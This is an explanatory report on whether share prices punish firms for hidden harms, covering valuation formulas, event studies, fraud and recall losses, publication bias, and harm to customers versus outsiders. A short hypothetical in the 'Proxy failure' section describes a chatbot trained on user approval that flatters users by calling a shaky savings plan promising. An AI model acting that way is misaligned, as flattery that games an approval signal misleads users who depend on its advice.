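# Whether investors and stock prices punish firms for hidden long-run harms

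## What a share price measures and how a hidden harm could lower it

Market discipline is the pressure investors put on a company when they think worse of its prospects, by paying less for its shares or charging more to lend to it. It is easier to see how this works when the damage appears at once, as with a factory explosion, than when it takes years to surface. Asbestos insulation, for example, sickened workers decades after they had breathed the dust, and its makers kept selling it for much of that time. The share price of such a firm could fall early, when the danger first becomes detectable, or late, when the lawsuits arrive, or never. The outcome depends on who bears the cost, what investors can find out, how long the harm takes to appear and whether anyone can make the firm pay.

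### The price as a sum of future payments

A share is a claim on the money that a company will pay its owners in future. CFA Institute's *Discounted Dividend Valuation* (2026), part of the syllabus for professional financial analysts, traces the usual way of valuing that claim to John Burr Williams's work of 1938. The value today is the sum of all expected payments, each marked down for the wait:

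P = Σ E[CF_t] / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

P is the price, E[CF_t] is the payment investors expect in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future money, including a premium for risk. If payments grow at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to next year's payment divided by (r − g). If investors expect a company to pay out $4 billion next year, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth 4/0.05, or $80 billion. At a discount rate of 9%, it is worth about $67 billion. CFA Institute warns analysts about this sensitivity.

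Now suppose that the company's product is doing damage that will cost the company an amount H in year T, with probability p. The expected payment in year T drops from CF_T to CF_T − pH, and no other year changes. The share value therefore falls by

pH / (1 + r)^T.

For a cost of $10 billion with a 30% chance of falling due, the loss of value today is as follows.

| Year in which the cost falls due | Discount rate of 8% | Discount rate of 3% |
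|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.78 billion | $2.91 billion |
| 15 | $0.95 billion | $1.93 billion |
| 30 | $0.30 billion | $1.24 billion |

At a discount rate of 8%, a thirty-year delay reduces a 3.5% fall in the $80 billion company's value to 0.4%, which nobody would notice on an ordinary trading day.

The 8% rate may not be the right one for such a cost. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets out a more general formula in which investors value a dollar more in some circumstances than in others. Ordinary profits tend to shrink in recessions, when investors value an extra dollar most, so investors discount those profits heavily. Under the same formula, a legal bill that is as likely to arrive in good times as in bad should be discounted at close to the safe interest rate. If that rate is 3%, an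 investor who discounts the bill at the same 8% as the profits will understate its present value by a factor of about two when it is fifteen years away and about four when it is thirty years away.

### Why a real harm can leave the price alone

H includes only the part of the damage that comes back to the firm as compensation, fines, recalls or lost sales, so the formula does not measure what the victims suffer. The share price also reflects investors' estimates of p, H and T, which may be wrong. A serious harm can therefore have no visible effect on the price in three ways.

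The firm may never pay for a hidden harm. If the injured people cannot trace the harm to its source, or have no legal claim, H is close to zero and a share price that ignores the harm still values the firm correctly. The firm may have worked out that paying some victims later is cheaper than fixing the product now.

Investors may not know about the harm. The cost to the firm is real, but they estimate p as zero because the evidence is in the company's files or in the bodies of people who have not yet fallen ill. The share is then overpriced until the facts come out.

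Investors may also know of the harm but misjudge it, or discount it so heavily that it barely affects the price. Misjudgment is a serious possibility. According to the popular account of the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, Robert Shiller, one of the laureates, showed in 1981 that share prices swing much more than dividends can explain. Economists still disagree about why. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes one camp that explains the swings by changing attitudes to risk and another that explains them by psychological error. The second camp also has to explain why clear-headed traders do not correct the error at a profit, and it usually points to obstacles that make such trades costly or risky. A harm twenty years away creates an obvious obstacle, since a trader who bets against the share may have to wait most of that time to be proved right.

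A share price can stay flat while harm accumulates for three reasons, each implying a different remedy. If the firm will never pay for the harm, the remedy is stronger liability. If investors do not know about the harm, the remedy is disclosure. If they know but disregard it, the remedy is harder to legislate. The price reaction when the facts become public can help distinguish these explanations. A sharp fall suggests that investors had not known about the harm or had badly underestimated its cost. No fall suggests that they expect the firm to escape payment, had already priced in the harm, or are still misjudging it.

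### How an event study measures the fall

The event study is the standard tool for estimating how far a piece of news moved a share price, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to a 1933 paper on stock splits and describes the version researchers still use.

The researcher first fixes the date of the news and an event window around it, often the day of the announcement and the day after, because companies sometimes release news once trading has closed. Next comes an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, typically 120 to 250 days long. Over that stretch the researcher fits the market model, a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's:

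R_i = α + β R_m + ε.

R_i is the return on the share and R_m is the return on the market. The intercept α is the share's expected return on a day when the market return is zero, β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market, and ε is the remaining noise. The estimation window ends before the event so that the news cannot affect the estimates of α and β. The abnormal return on any later day is the actual return minus the return the line predicts, R_i − (α + β R_m). The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

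The $80 billion company in the earlier example has a beta of 1.2 and an intercept near zero. On the day a newspaper reports that its product is dangerous, its share price falls 5% while the market rises 1%. The model predicted a gain of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −5 − 1.2 = −6.2%, a loss of about $5 billion. The raw fall of 5% would give a loss of $4 billion.

The last step is a significance test to check whether ordinary noise could have produced the same number. The researcher divides the abnormal return, here −6.2%, by the standard deviation of the share's usual daily noise. If that standard deviation is 2%, the result is −3.1, beyond the −1.96 at which researchers conventionally reject the idea that nothing happened. If it is 4%, the result is −1.55 and the same $5 billion loss could be chance. Longer windows make the test harder to pass because noise accumulates. Over five days,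 the share with 2% daily noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5%, so a total loss of 6.2% gives only −1.4.

A single company therefore makes a poor subject. MacKinlay calculates that when daily noise is 2%, a test on one firm detects a true effect of 2% only 17% of the time, while a test on twenty firms, each with its own event, detects it 99% of the time. Pooling events lets the method detect small effects. In MacKinlay's example of 600 earnings announcements by thirty large US companies, firms with bad news lost an average of 0.68% on the day, almost seven standard errors from zero.

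Courts cannot pool price reactions across companies, and a statistically insignificant result for one company is weak evidence that the news did not matter. EventStudyTools, which provides event-study software, describes a shareholder suit against the oil-services company Halliburton in which the court examined six dates of damaging disclosures. The price reaction was statistically insignificant on five of them, and the court let the class action proceed only on the sixth.

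### What the measured loss leaves out

An event study measures a stock's abnormal return around the date of an event, such as the disclosure of a harm. A harm that is never revealed has no such date and no abnormal return to measure, so event studies cover only the cases that came to light. If the best-hidden harms stay hidden, we can learn little about how often markets punish harm in general, even from many studies that find sharp price falls.

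The method also misses whatever investors had already guessed. In MacKinlay's data, companies with bad earnings news had lost 0.86% over the twenty trading days before the announcement, more than half of the 1.54% they had lost by the end of the announcement day. With slow harms the problem can be much worse. If investors already put the chance of a $10 billion bill at 80%, confirming it lowers the company's market value by only the last $2 billion (ignoring the discount for delay), so a study of the confirmation day will capture only a fifth of the true cost. MacKinlay says new regulation is hard to study this way because legislators debate it in public for months and prices adjust gradually.

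Widening the window is the natural response, but the method is least reliable over long windows. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that if the model of normal returns is wrong, as it almost certainly is, the estimated effect of the news is generally wrong too. The error hardly matters over a day or two when a study covers many events on randomly scattered dates, but it accumulates over months. An error of 0.03% a day is negligible in a two-day window, but over a trading year of 250 days it adds up to 7.5%, more than the loss in the example above.

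Turbulent markets also increase the error. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of the 2008 financial crisis, which had found that companies with ties to the incoming US Treasury Secretary gained a great deal from the announcement of his appointment. When they replaced the usual model with a synthetic control, a portfolio of other shares chosen because its past returns tracked those of the connected companies, the gains disappeared. A slide over the two years in which a harm gradually became common knowledge is therefore not solid evidence, unlike a two-day fall after a surprise revelation in a calm market.

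Finally, the $5 billion in the example is a loss to shareholders. The people the product injured may have lost a tenth of that or ten times as much, and the share price does not show which.

### Market efficiency and the cost of finding out

Event studies rely on prices absorbing public news quickly. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and distinguished three forms of efficiency by the kind of information reflected. In the weak form, prices reflect past prices. In the semi-strong form, they reflect everything obviously public, such as annual reports. In the strong form, they reflect even what only a few people know. Fama judged that the evidence of the time supported the first two forms well, but he called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true.

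The relevant form of the efficient market hypothesis here is the semi-strong one, which implies that a published study linking a product to disease should be reflected in the manufacturer's share price. It implies nothing about an unpublished study in the manufacturer's own laboratory, so a market can be efficient in this sense and still value a dangerous company as though it were safe.

Even this limited claim is hard to test. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, a researcher can call a return abnormal only by assuming a model of normal returns. If shares in harmful companies earn poor returns over the following decade, investors may have overlooked the harm, or the model may have overestimated the shares' normal return.

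A deeper obstacle is that prices can omit even information that anyone could obtain with enough effort. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot reflect everything when information is costly to gather. If they did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But that could not last either, because prices would then contain no research and the first trader to do some would profit.

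Their model escapes the contradiction by adding noise. Part of a share's return is something traders can learn at a cost c, and the rest nobody can learn. Random changes in the supply of shares also move the price, so traders who have not paid can infer only part of what the informed ones know. Traders keep buying information until its advantage just covers its cost. At that point, provided that some traders but not all have paid, the fraction of the learnable part that the price fails to reveal is

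(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and n is the ratio of learnable to unlearnable variation in the return. With 2ac = 0.1 and n = 1, the price conceals about 11% of what research could reveal. Doubling the cost of the research raises that to 22%. Keeping the original cost but lowering n to 0.25, so that even diligent research settles little, raises it to 42%. Past a certain cost nobody buys the information and the price contains none of it. Slow harms tend to score badly on both counts, since the research is expensive and leaves a great deal uncertain.

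Kadan and Manela (2026) estimate the reward for such research in *The Value of Information*. Informed traders profit at the expense of people who trade for unrelated reasons, and Kadan and Manela infer those people's losses from how prices move against incoming orders. For US shares between 2003 and 2024, the value of being informed about an average company was about $13,700 a day, or $3.5 million a year. Across the whole market it was 0.04% of total share value a year, less than a tenth of what investors paid active fund managers over the same period. One interpretation they offer is that the market is already highly efficient. The estimate is still discouraging for anyone who hopes traders will uncover slow harms, because it covers all private information about a company. A long study of how one product affects its users would have to compete for that $3.5 million with quicker work on next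 quarter's earnings. But the figure is an average, and a trader who alone knew of a coming $5 billion loss could make far more.

### Proxy failure

Some harms are especially hard to detect because the easiest measurements to take improve as the harm grows. Proxy failure is harm that arises when a system improves a measured target while the thing the target stood for gets worse. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval, on the theory that people approve of good advice. But people also approve of being told they are right. Someone describes a shaky plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, the chatbot calls it promising, and the person taps the thumbs-up button. As training continues, approval rises while the advice gets worse.

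An investor who studies this company finds satisfied users and growing subscriptions, and both raise the expected payments in the share price formula. To find the harm, someone would have to track the users long enough to learn what happened to their savings.

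## How much value firms lose when misconduct or a harmful product is revealed

When damaging facts about a company come out, its shareholders often lose far more than the company later pays in fines and damages. Economists usually attribute the excess to lost reputation. Customers, suppliers, staff and lenders trust the firm less and deal with it on worse terms, so investors expect lower profits. A firm could therefore lose value over a hidden harm even if no court ever made it pay. Estimates of the total loss range from a third of one percent to more than a third of a firm's market value. Some of that variation reflects differences between types of case, such as a faulty car part and a faked balance sheet, and the rest comes from how researchers choose, date and test their cases.

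### Splitting the loss into three parts

Researchers usually divide the fall in a firm's value as follows:

total loss = fines and damages + correction of inflated value + reputational loss.

When misconduct is revealed, a firm's share price falls partly because investors expect the firm to pay fines and damages. The price also loses whatever value false information had added. If shares in an industry trade at 1.5 times the book value of the firms' assets, a firm that overstates its assets by $10 million raises its market value by about $15 million. It loses that $15 million when investors learn the true figure, even if nobody punishes it or trusts it any less.

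Researchers cannot observe a reputational loss directly, so they measure the total loss in firm value with an event study, subtract estimates of the other two components based on legal and accounting records, and treat the remainder as reputational.

The $80 billion company in the earlier example lost $5 billion on the day a newspaper reported that its product was dangerous. If it eventually pays $1.5 billion in damages, and $1 billion of its old value came from exaggerated sales figures, a researcher would attribute the remaining $2.5 billion, half the loss, to reputation. The table shows how that share changes if the other two estimates are wrong.

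| Billions of dollars | Researcher's estimate | If investors had feared damages of $3 billion | If, in addition, the inflated value was $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fines and damages | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correction of inflated value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The fall in the share price reflects the costs investors expected that day, but the researcher uses the costs the firm actually paid years later. Investors' overestimates and underestimates may cancel out over hundreds of firms. They may not for a single firm, and the whole error is then counted as part of its reputational loss.

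The remainder, which is the reputational loss, also contains all the noise in the total. With daily noise of 2%, or $1.6 billion, the total loss of $5 billion is statistically significant, but the reputational loss of $2.5 billion is not, because it is only about 1.6 times the noise.

For harmful products, it is unclear even how to separate reputational losses from corrections. When buyers abandon a product they now know to be dangerous, the lost profit could count as reputational, because customers have left, or equally well as a correction, because the firm earned that profit only while its customers were misinformed. The two are easier to separate in accounting fraud, because the firm eventually restates its accounts, and the most detailed estimates are for this kind of misconduct.

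### The cost of accounting fraud

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 firms that US federal authorities, mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. The study followed the cases until November 2005 and recorded every fine and settlement.

The legal penalties were small, averaging $23.5 million per firm. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and the median fine was $890,000. Shareholder lawsuits cost more in total, but the median payment in the 231 suits was about $800,000. A few very large cases, such as the $2.83 billion settlement over accounting at the services company Cendant, raised the averages.

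Firms lost an average of 25% of their value, relative to the market, on the day of the news that first drew the authorities' attention. Share prices fell a further 14% on average when investigations were announced, and the whole process typically took more than four years. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns on the announcement days only, because unrelated news could have moved the shares on the days between. The 384 firms with both share price and accounting data lost an average of 38% of their value, and $152.5 billion in total.

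| | Billions of dollars | Share of total loss | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and settlements | 13.6 | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Correction of inflated value | 37.4 | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Reputational loss | 101.5 | 66.6% | $2.71 |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% | $4.08 |

For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about three more when the misconduct was revealed. The reputational loss was roughly 7.5 times the legal penalties. Among the 194 firms that survived the enforcement process as independent companies, the reputational loss was higher, at $3.83 per dollar of inflated value.

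If the remainder measures reputation, it should be larger where business depends more on trust. Karpoff and colleagues found modest evidence of this. Reputation made up a larger share of the loss at firms that spent money on research and at firms with many intangible assets, whose dealings rest on promises that are hard to write into a contract. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold.

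The correction is the least reliable of the estimates. Karpoff and colleagues took each firm's largest annual write-off after the fraud and multiplied it by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry. For 47 firms they could also work from restated earnings, which halved the correction and raised reputation's share of the loss from 47% to 72%. Their main results use the write-off method, which gives reputation the smaller share.

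But both methods use an industry-wide multiple, and a firm that fakes its growth may trade at a much higher one. The $80 billion company's value depended on expected growth of 3%. If investors learn that true growth is 2%, its value drops to 4/0.06, or about $67 billion. The company loses $13 billion without writing off any assets, and the calculation would count the whole loss as reputational.

Karpoff and colleagues tested a milder version of this worry. When they assumed ratios of market to book value 50% above normal, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. The loss would disappear only if the true correction were about 3.7 times their estimate. That would be a large error, but one of their own results suggests that some error of this kind exists. Reputation accounted for a larger share of the loss at firms whose stock had risen more during the fraud.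 They treat the rise as a measure of the fraud's seriousness, but the same pattern would appear if part of the "reputational" loss were the reversal of earlier overpricing.

The finding that penalties were a small part of the loss is therefore much more reliable than the $2.71 figure. The mean loss was $397 million but the median was only $21 million, so a few large companies account for most of the total dollar losses. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended.

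### Recalls and safety failures

Accounting fraud may be an extreme case, because it destroys investors' confidence in the numbers they use. Product recalls are closer to the harms this report covers, because the products endanger customers.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied recalls of cars and drugs and found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls. Shareholders of competing firms also lost money, perhaps because investors had grown suspicious of the whole industry. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same title and found much weaker evidence of losses.

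Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, followed three American and three Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992 and found that recalls cost shareholders money. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, cite Barber and Darrough's estimate for US car recalls as a small average loss of 0.32% over two days. They also cite a one-day loss of 1.7% after air disasters caused by pilot error.

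A loss of 0.32% would take about $260 million off the $80 billion company, a sixth of its normal daily movement. The loss may be this small partly because recalls were routine. According to UC Davis' announcement of the research, *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*, the three American firms recalled between 44% and 50% of the cars they sold over those twenty years. Investors who expect frequent recalls have already allowed for most of the cost, so they learn little from each announcement. Many recalls also concern defects that a dealer can fix in an afternoon. The average loss from a recall is therefore a poor guide to the loss when a firm is found to have sold a deadly product.

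The recall of Firestone tires in 2000, many of them fitted to Ford's Explorer, was a far more serious case. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) concludes that investors at first overreacted, pricing in every loss they could imagine, then corrected the price as the actual costs became known. A two-day event study would have missed the recovery. Competitors gained value, probably because drivers could buy their tires and cars instead. Jarrell and Peltzman found the opposite, so a recall can help or hurt the rest of an industry, depending on whether buyers blame the firm or the kind of product.

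Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, took a different approach and estimated an economic model of recalls in which a firm would lose 8.3% of its value if it lost its reputation entirely. The fraud figures imply a much larger loss of about 25%, which is two-thirds of the average 38% fall. Both could be right, since a manufacturer with a bad safety record but honest accounts can still borrow, while a firm with false accounts may be unable to. But we would also expect this gap if the fraud estimate included errors from elsewhere.

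### Why published losses are too large

A study that finds a large and statistically significant loss is easier to publish than one that finds no effect. Researchers know this, so they may not write up a null result, or may try several event windows until one gives a significant result. The average loss across published studies is then larger than the true loss, even if every calculation is correct.

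De Batz and Kočenda measured this publication bias in research on financial crimes, including accounting fraud, insider trading and price manipulation by listed firms. They searched the literature up to May 2020 and collected 480 estimates from 111 event studies, covering about 32,500 crimes in 17 countries. The simple average of these estimates was a loss of 4.8% over an event window of about four days.

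Researchers can detect unpublished results by comparing the losses reported in small and large studies. Suppose the true loss from a certain kind of news is 1%. A large study with a standard error of 0.25% will find a significant loss if its estimate exceeds about 0.5%, which it almost always will. A small study with a standard error of 2% will find one only if its estimate exceeds about 4%. If journals print only significant results, every small study in print will report at least four times the true loss.

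Researchers look for this pattern in a funnel plot, which plots each estimate horizontally and its precision vertically. Without bias, precise estimates cluster near the true value at the top and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides below, like an upside-down funnel. Bias removes one side of the funnel. In de Batz and Kočenda's plots, small losses and gains were scarce among the imprecise studies. The test statistics also bunched just past the conventional significance thresholds.

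A regression turns the picture into a number:

AR = β₀ + β₁ SE + ε.

AR is the abnormal return a study reports, SE is its standard error, and ε is everything else that makes studies differ. If there is no bias, the reported loss should not depend on the standard error, so β₁ should be zero. The constant β₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. When de Batz and Kočenda expressed returns per day, β₁ was about −1.6, so each extra percentage point of standard error went with about 1.6 points more reported loss.

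After correction, the average loss fell from the published 4.8% to 1.3%. A calculation from daily returns gave a loss of about 2.1% over the same four days. The corrected estimate also depends on the method. Methods that assume a straight-line relationship, like the regression above, gave an average loss of 1.7%. Methods without that assumption, some of which rely mainly on the most precise studies, gave 0.4%.

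A funnel plot can be lopsided even without publication bias. A study of forty spectacular frauds will find a large average loss, but also a large standard error, because the sample is small and share prices swing widely during scandals. In the regression, this would look like selective publication. De Batz and Kočenda addressed the problem by controlling for 22 features of the studies, such as whether they covered only accounting fraud, only US firms or only allegations. The slope shrank from −1.6 to −1.4, so most of the pattern remained. However, these features measure the severity of a crime only crudely, so part of the correction for publication bias may still remove real differences between large and small scandals.

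Some differences remained after correction. The corrected loss averaged 0.95% a day for accounting fraud and 0.35% for broader violations of securities law. It was 0.70% a day in the United States and 0.28% elsewhere. The strongest evidence of manipulation came from "exotic" event windows, meaning lengths that few other researchers use. The bias was particularly strong in these windows, as we would expect if researchers had tried several and kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

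### Cyber incidents and overconfident tests

Individual studies can also overstate the certainty of a loss. The basic significance test assumes that events are independent of each other and that shares are no more volatile on the day of the news than on ordinary days. Research on cyber incidents such as data theft and ransomware shows that results can depend heavily on these assumptions.

In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied 167 incidents from 2012 to 2022 at 73 North American companies. The companies' shares lost between 0.7% and 0.9% over the three days around the first headline, depending on the model used to estimate normal returns. Earlier studies found similar losses and generally concluded that such incidents reduce a firm's value.

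The firms in this sample resembled one another, and many were technology companies. Their shares tended to move together for reasons that had nothing to do with hackers, so each new incident added less independent information than the test assumed. If the average correlation between firms' abnormal returns is r and there are n firms, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)r).

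The average correlation between firms' returns was only 0.012, but with 48 firms that is enough to make the true standard error 1.25 times the one calculated by assuming independence. With 400 firms it would be 2.4 times as large, so a larger sample improves precision less than it appears to.

News also makes share prices more volatile, and some firms' shares fall sharply after an incident while others rise. A test that compares the average return with volatility in a quiet month will therefore produce too many significant results. The remedy is to use the spread of returns across the firms on the event days.

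Maréchal and colleagues made both adjustments for a group of 126 incidents with an average loss of 0.78%. The conventional test gave a test statistic of −2.43, past the usual threshold of −1.96. Allowing for correlation shrank it to −1.81, and allowing for volatility as well shrank it to −1.03, which could easily be due to chance. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result, but it is an earlier version of the same study, so it adds no independent support.

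The estimated loss hardly changed, but under the adjusted test it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from that test suggests that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of a little over 2% to a small gain, so it would be wrong to conclude that cyber incidents cost shareholders nothing.

Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types of incident and found a statistically significant loss in firm value only for data breaches. The average loss was 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, but the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the average. The result was significant at the 10% level in one version of the analysis and the 5% level in another. Eleven tests at the 10% level would produce about one significant result by chance. Data breaches could plausibly reduce a firm's value because they expose its own customers, but this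 evidence is weak.

### Why measured first reactions can be too small

Errors in dating events push estimates of the loss down. Bad news about a company often comes out in pieces over several years, and a researcher who starts with a later piece will miss the main fall in the share price.

Managers at the software company Computer Associates misreported more than $500 million of revenue between 1998 and 2000. The *New York Times* exposed the practice in April 2001, and the shares fell 8.8% relative to the market. Researchers who relied on the standard databases of corporate misconduct would have dated the event between ten months and four years later, because those databases record when a firm corrected its accounts, when shareholders sued or when the SEC acted. New details of the fraud kept emerging until 2010, on 49 separate days.

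In *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2014), Karpoff, Koester and colleagues reconstructed the history of all 1,099 cases in which the SEC took action for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2011, then compared the true date of first disclosure with the earliest date in four widely used databases.

| Database | Events it records | Mean delay in days | Median delay in days | Share of the average first-day loss missed |
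|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Corrected accounts | 187 | 14 | 56% |
| Audit Analytics | Corrected accounts | 242 | 66 | 64% |
| Securities Class Action Clearinghouse | Shareholder lawsuits | 150 | 23 | 71% |
| SEC accounting and auditing releases | Enforcement action | 1,017 | 991 | 73% |

If a database dates a case even two weeks late, a typical event window misses the first reaction. For cases in the Government Accountability Office's database, the average one-day loss was 7.1% on the database's date and 16.2% on the date the news first came out. Karpoff and colleagues added up the losses over every day of news about these cases, including later announcements, and found a total of about 50%. The losses on the database's dates made up less than a sixth of that.

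The same databases can also shrink the average loss by including events that are hardly misconduct. About 89% of the corrections listed by the Government Accountability Office never led to charges of fraud, and many were honest mistakes. Share prices barely moved on such news. If one event in ten is a serious fraud that lowers the firm's share price by 16%, and the other nine have no effect, the average loss is 1.6%, even though no single event caused a loss of that size.

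Late dates may also make the corrected average loss of 1.3% for financial crimes too low. De Batz and Kočenda excluded studies of unintentional errors and required each study to specify when the crime first became public, but dates taken from a database could still have been months late. Their sample also mixes large frauds with lesser breaches. If every study had missed 73% of the first reaction, as happened with the worst of the four databases, a measured loss of 1.3% would imply a true loss of 4.8%, about the same as the published average before correction. That is an upper limit, because many studies did not use these databases. About 42% of the estimates came from crimes disclosed in newspapers, where the dates are likely to be more accurate.

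### The range that survives

These corrections cannot all be combined into one adjustment, because nobody knows how many of the 111 studies used late dates or how severe their cases were. The following ranges are reasonable readings of the evidence.

| News | Average loss of market value |
|---|---|
| US car recall, over two days | About 0.3% |
| Cyber incident, over three days | About 0.8%, possibly zero |
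| Air disaster caused by pilot error, on the day | About 1.7% |
| Financial crime of any kind, over about four days | 1% to 2%, and up to 5% if late dates are common |
| Misrepresentation that led to SEC action, on the first day | 14% to 25% |
| Misrepresentation that led to SEC action, over all announcements | 38% or more |

The very large losses come from cases serious enough for the SEC to pursue. Publication bias does not explain them well, because Karpoff and colleagues tried to include every such case, not just those with dramatic price falls. But the SEC pursues the worst frauds, many at small firms that did not survive, so these losses are a poor guide to what a large, profitable company with honest accounts would lose if its product turned out to be harmful.

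A loss of around 2% or less is the more natural starting point for such a company, though the loss could be much larger if the product proves deadly or many customers leave. For a company worth $80 billion, 2% is $1.6 billion, which is enough to worry the board but no more than the shares might gain or lose on an ordinary day.

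## Why harm to outsiders costs shareholders less than harm to customers

When a firm with honest accounts sells a harmful product, its losses depend partly on whether people keep dealing with it, which depends on who was hurt. Customers, suppliers, staff and investors are the firm's trading partners (called "second parties" in the research literature), and they can protect themselves by leaving or asking for better terms. Outsiders ("third parties"), such as the neighbors of a polluting plant, have no dealings with the firm to break off. Most studies of share prices find that harming trading partners damages a firm's reputation as well as bringing legal bills, whereas harming outsiders costs it little more than what courts and regulators make it pay.

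### What customers can do and neighbors cannot

Jonathan Karpoff, who co-wrote the study of accounting fraud, gives the example of an electroplating company whose dumping hurts fishermen but not its customers. The customers still get the metal coating they paid for, perhaps at a lower price because dumping waste costs less than treating it, so they have no selfish reason to go elsewhere.

Suppose instead that the company saves money by making the coating too thin, so that parts rust early. Its customers will switch to a competitor, insist on inspecting every batch or demand a discount. Nobody has to organize them, because each one acts to protect itself. If their reactions permanently reduce the company's payments to shareholders by 3%, the share price should fall by 3% as soon as investors expect the loss, before any court has heard a case.

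The fishermen need a court, a regulator or a public outcry. To win in court, they must show that this company's waste, and not someone else's, killed the fish. A boycott is hard to sustain because every customer who joins gives up a satisfactory supplier while the fishermen get most of the benefit, so many sympathetic customers will leave it to others.

If customers keep buying, the share price should fall by about the expected sanction, which is the probability of the firm being caught multiplied by the present value of what it would then pay. Revealing the harm sharply raises that probability, so the main uncertainty becomes how much the firm would pay.

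The theory doesn't account for customers who might take the dumping as a sign that the company also cuts corners on their orders. If many customers reasoned this way, harm to outsiders would damage the firm's reputation too. Finding out how often that happens requires data.

### The test on British financial firms

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides the cleanest comparison of harm to outsiders and harm to customers. Between 2001 and early 2011, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had established misconduct and fixed the penalty. Investors then learned about the offense, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so firms were unlikely to face many further legal costs. These conditions remove much of the error in the usual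 calculation of reputational loss.

The regulators announced 341 sanctions over the period, 83 of them against listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of those 83 cases. They excluded 28 because the news had become public early, and 15 more because the compensation was unspecified, the firm had changed hands or other company news came out at the same time.

The victims were customers or investors in 26 of the 40 cases. Ten of those 26 involved the mis-selling of financial products, such as mortgage policies that did not suit their buyers. The other 14 cases harmed outsiders, for example through lax checks on money laundering or failures to report trades to the regulator.

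| Average, as a percentage of market value | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.31 |
| Harm to outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | None (a gain of 0.43) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

The reputational loss across all 40 cases was about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. All of that loss came from cases where the victims were customers or investors. Firms that had harmed outsiders paid slightly larger fines on average, yet their shares rose slightly, though the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest the gain may reflect investors' relief that the regulator had not found something worse.

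They also checked whether the "reputational" loss was really the profit a firm would forgo by stopping the misconduct. If it was, share prices should have fallen further after clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than after carelessness with customers' data. They found no such difference.

But fourteen cases is a small sample, and the margin of error around the average for harm to outsiders runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of more than 2%, so the study could have missed a moderate reputational loss. When Armour and colleagues controlled for the size of the firm, the penalty, the industry and the financial crisis, the gap in reputational loss between the two groups narrowed from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5, though it remained significant. When they put back most of the discarded cases, for a total of 80, the average fall for harm to customers and investors halved to 1.3%,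 while the average for harm to outsiders stayed near zero.

The two groups also differ in how serious the offenses were. Seven of the 14 cases of harm to outsiders were failures to report transactions, for which HSBC and UBS each paid £100,000. Selling thousands of families the wrong mortgage policy is worse than filing incomplete reports. Investors may have reacted little to the reporting failures because they were minor offenses. We need cases in which outsiders suffered serious harm to separate the effect of who the victims were from the effect of how badly they were harmed.

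### Environmental violations

Investors notice pollution, the obvious example of harm to outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) collected 478 environmental violations by US-listed firms between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the first news was an allegation and 1.58% when it was a formal charge. Both losses are larger than the 0.3% for a typical car recall.

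Legal costs were large enough to explain the falls in share price. Fines and damages averaged $13.2 million where the records gave a figure, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. Among the cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, while the share price fell by an average of 0.62%.

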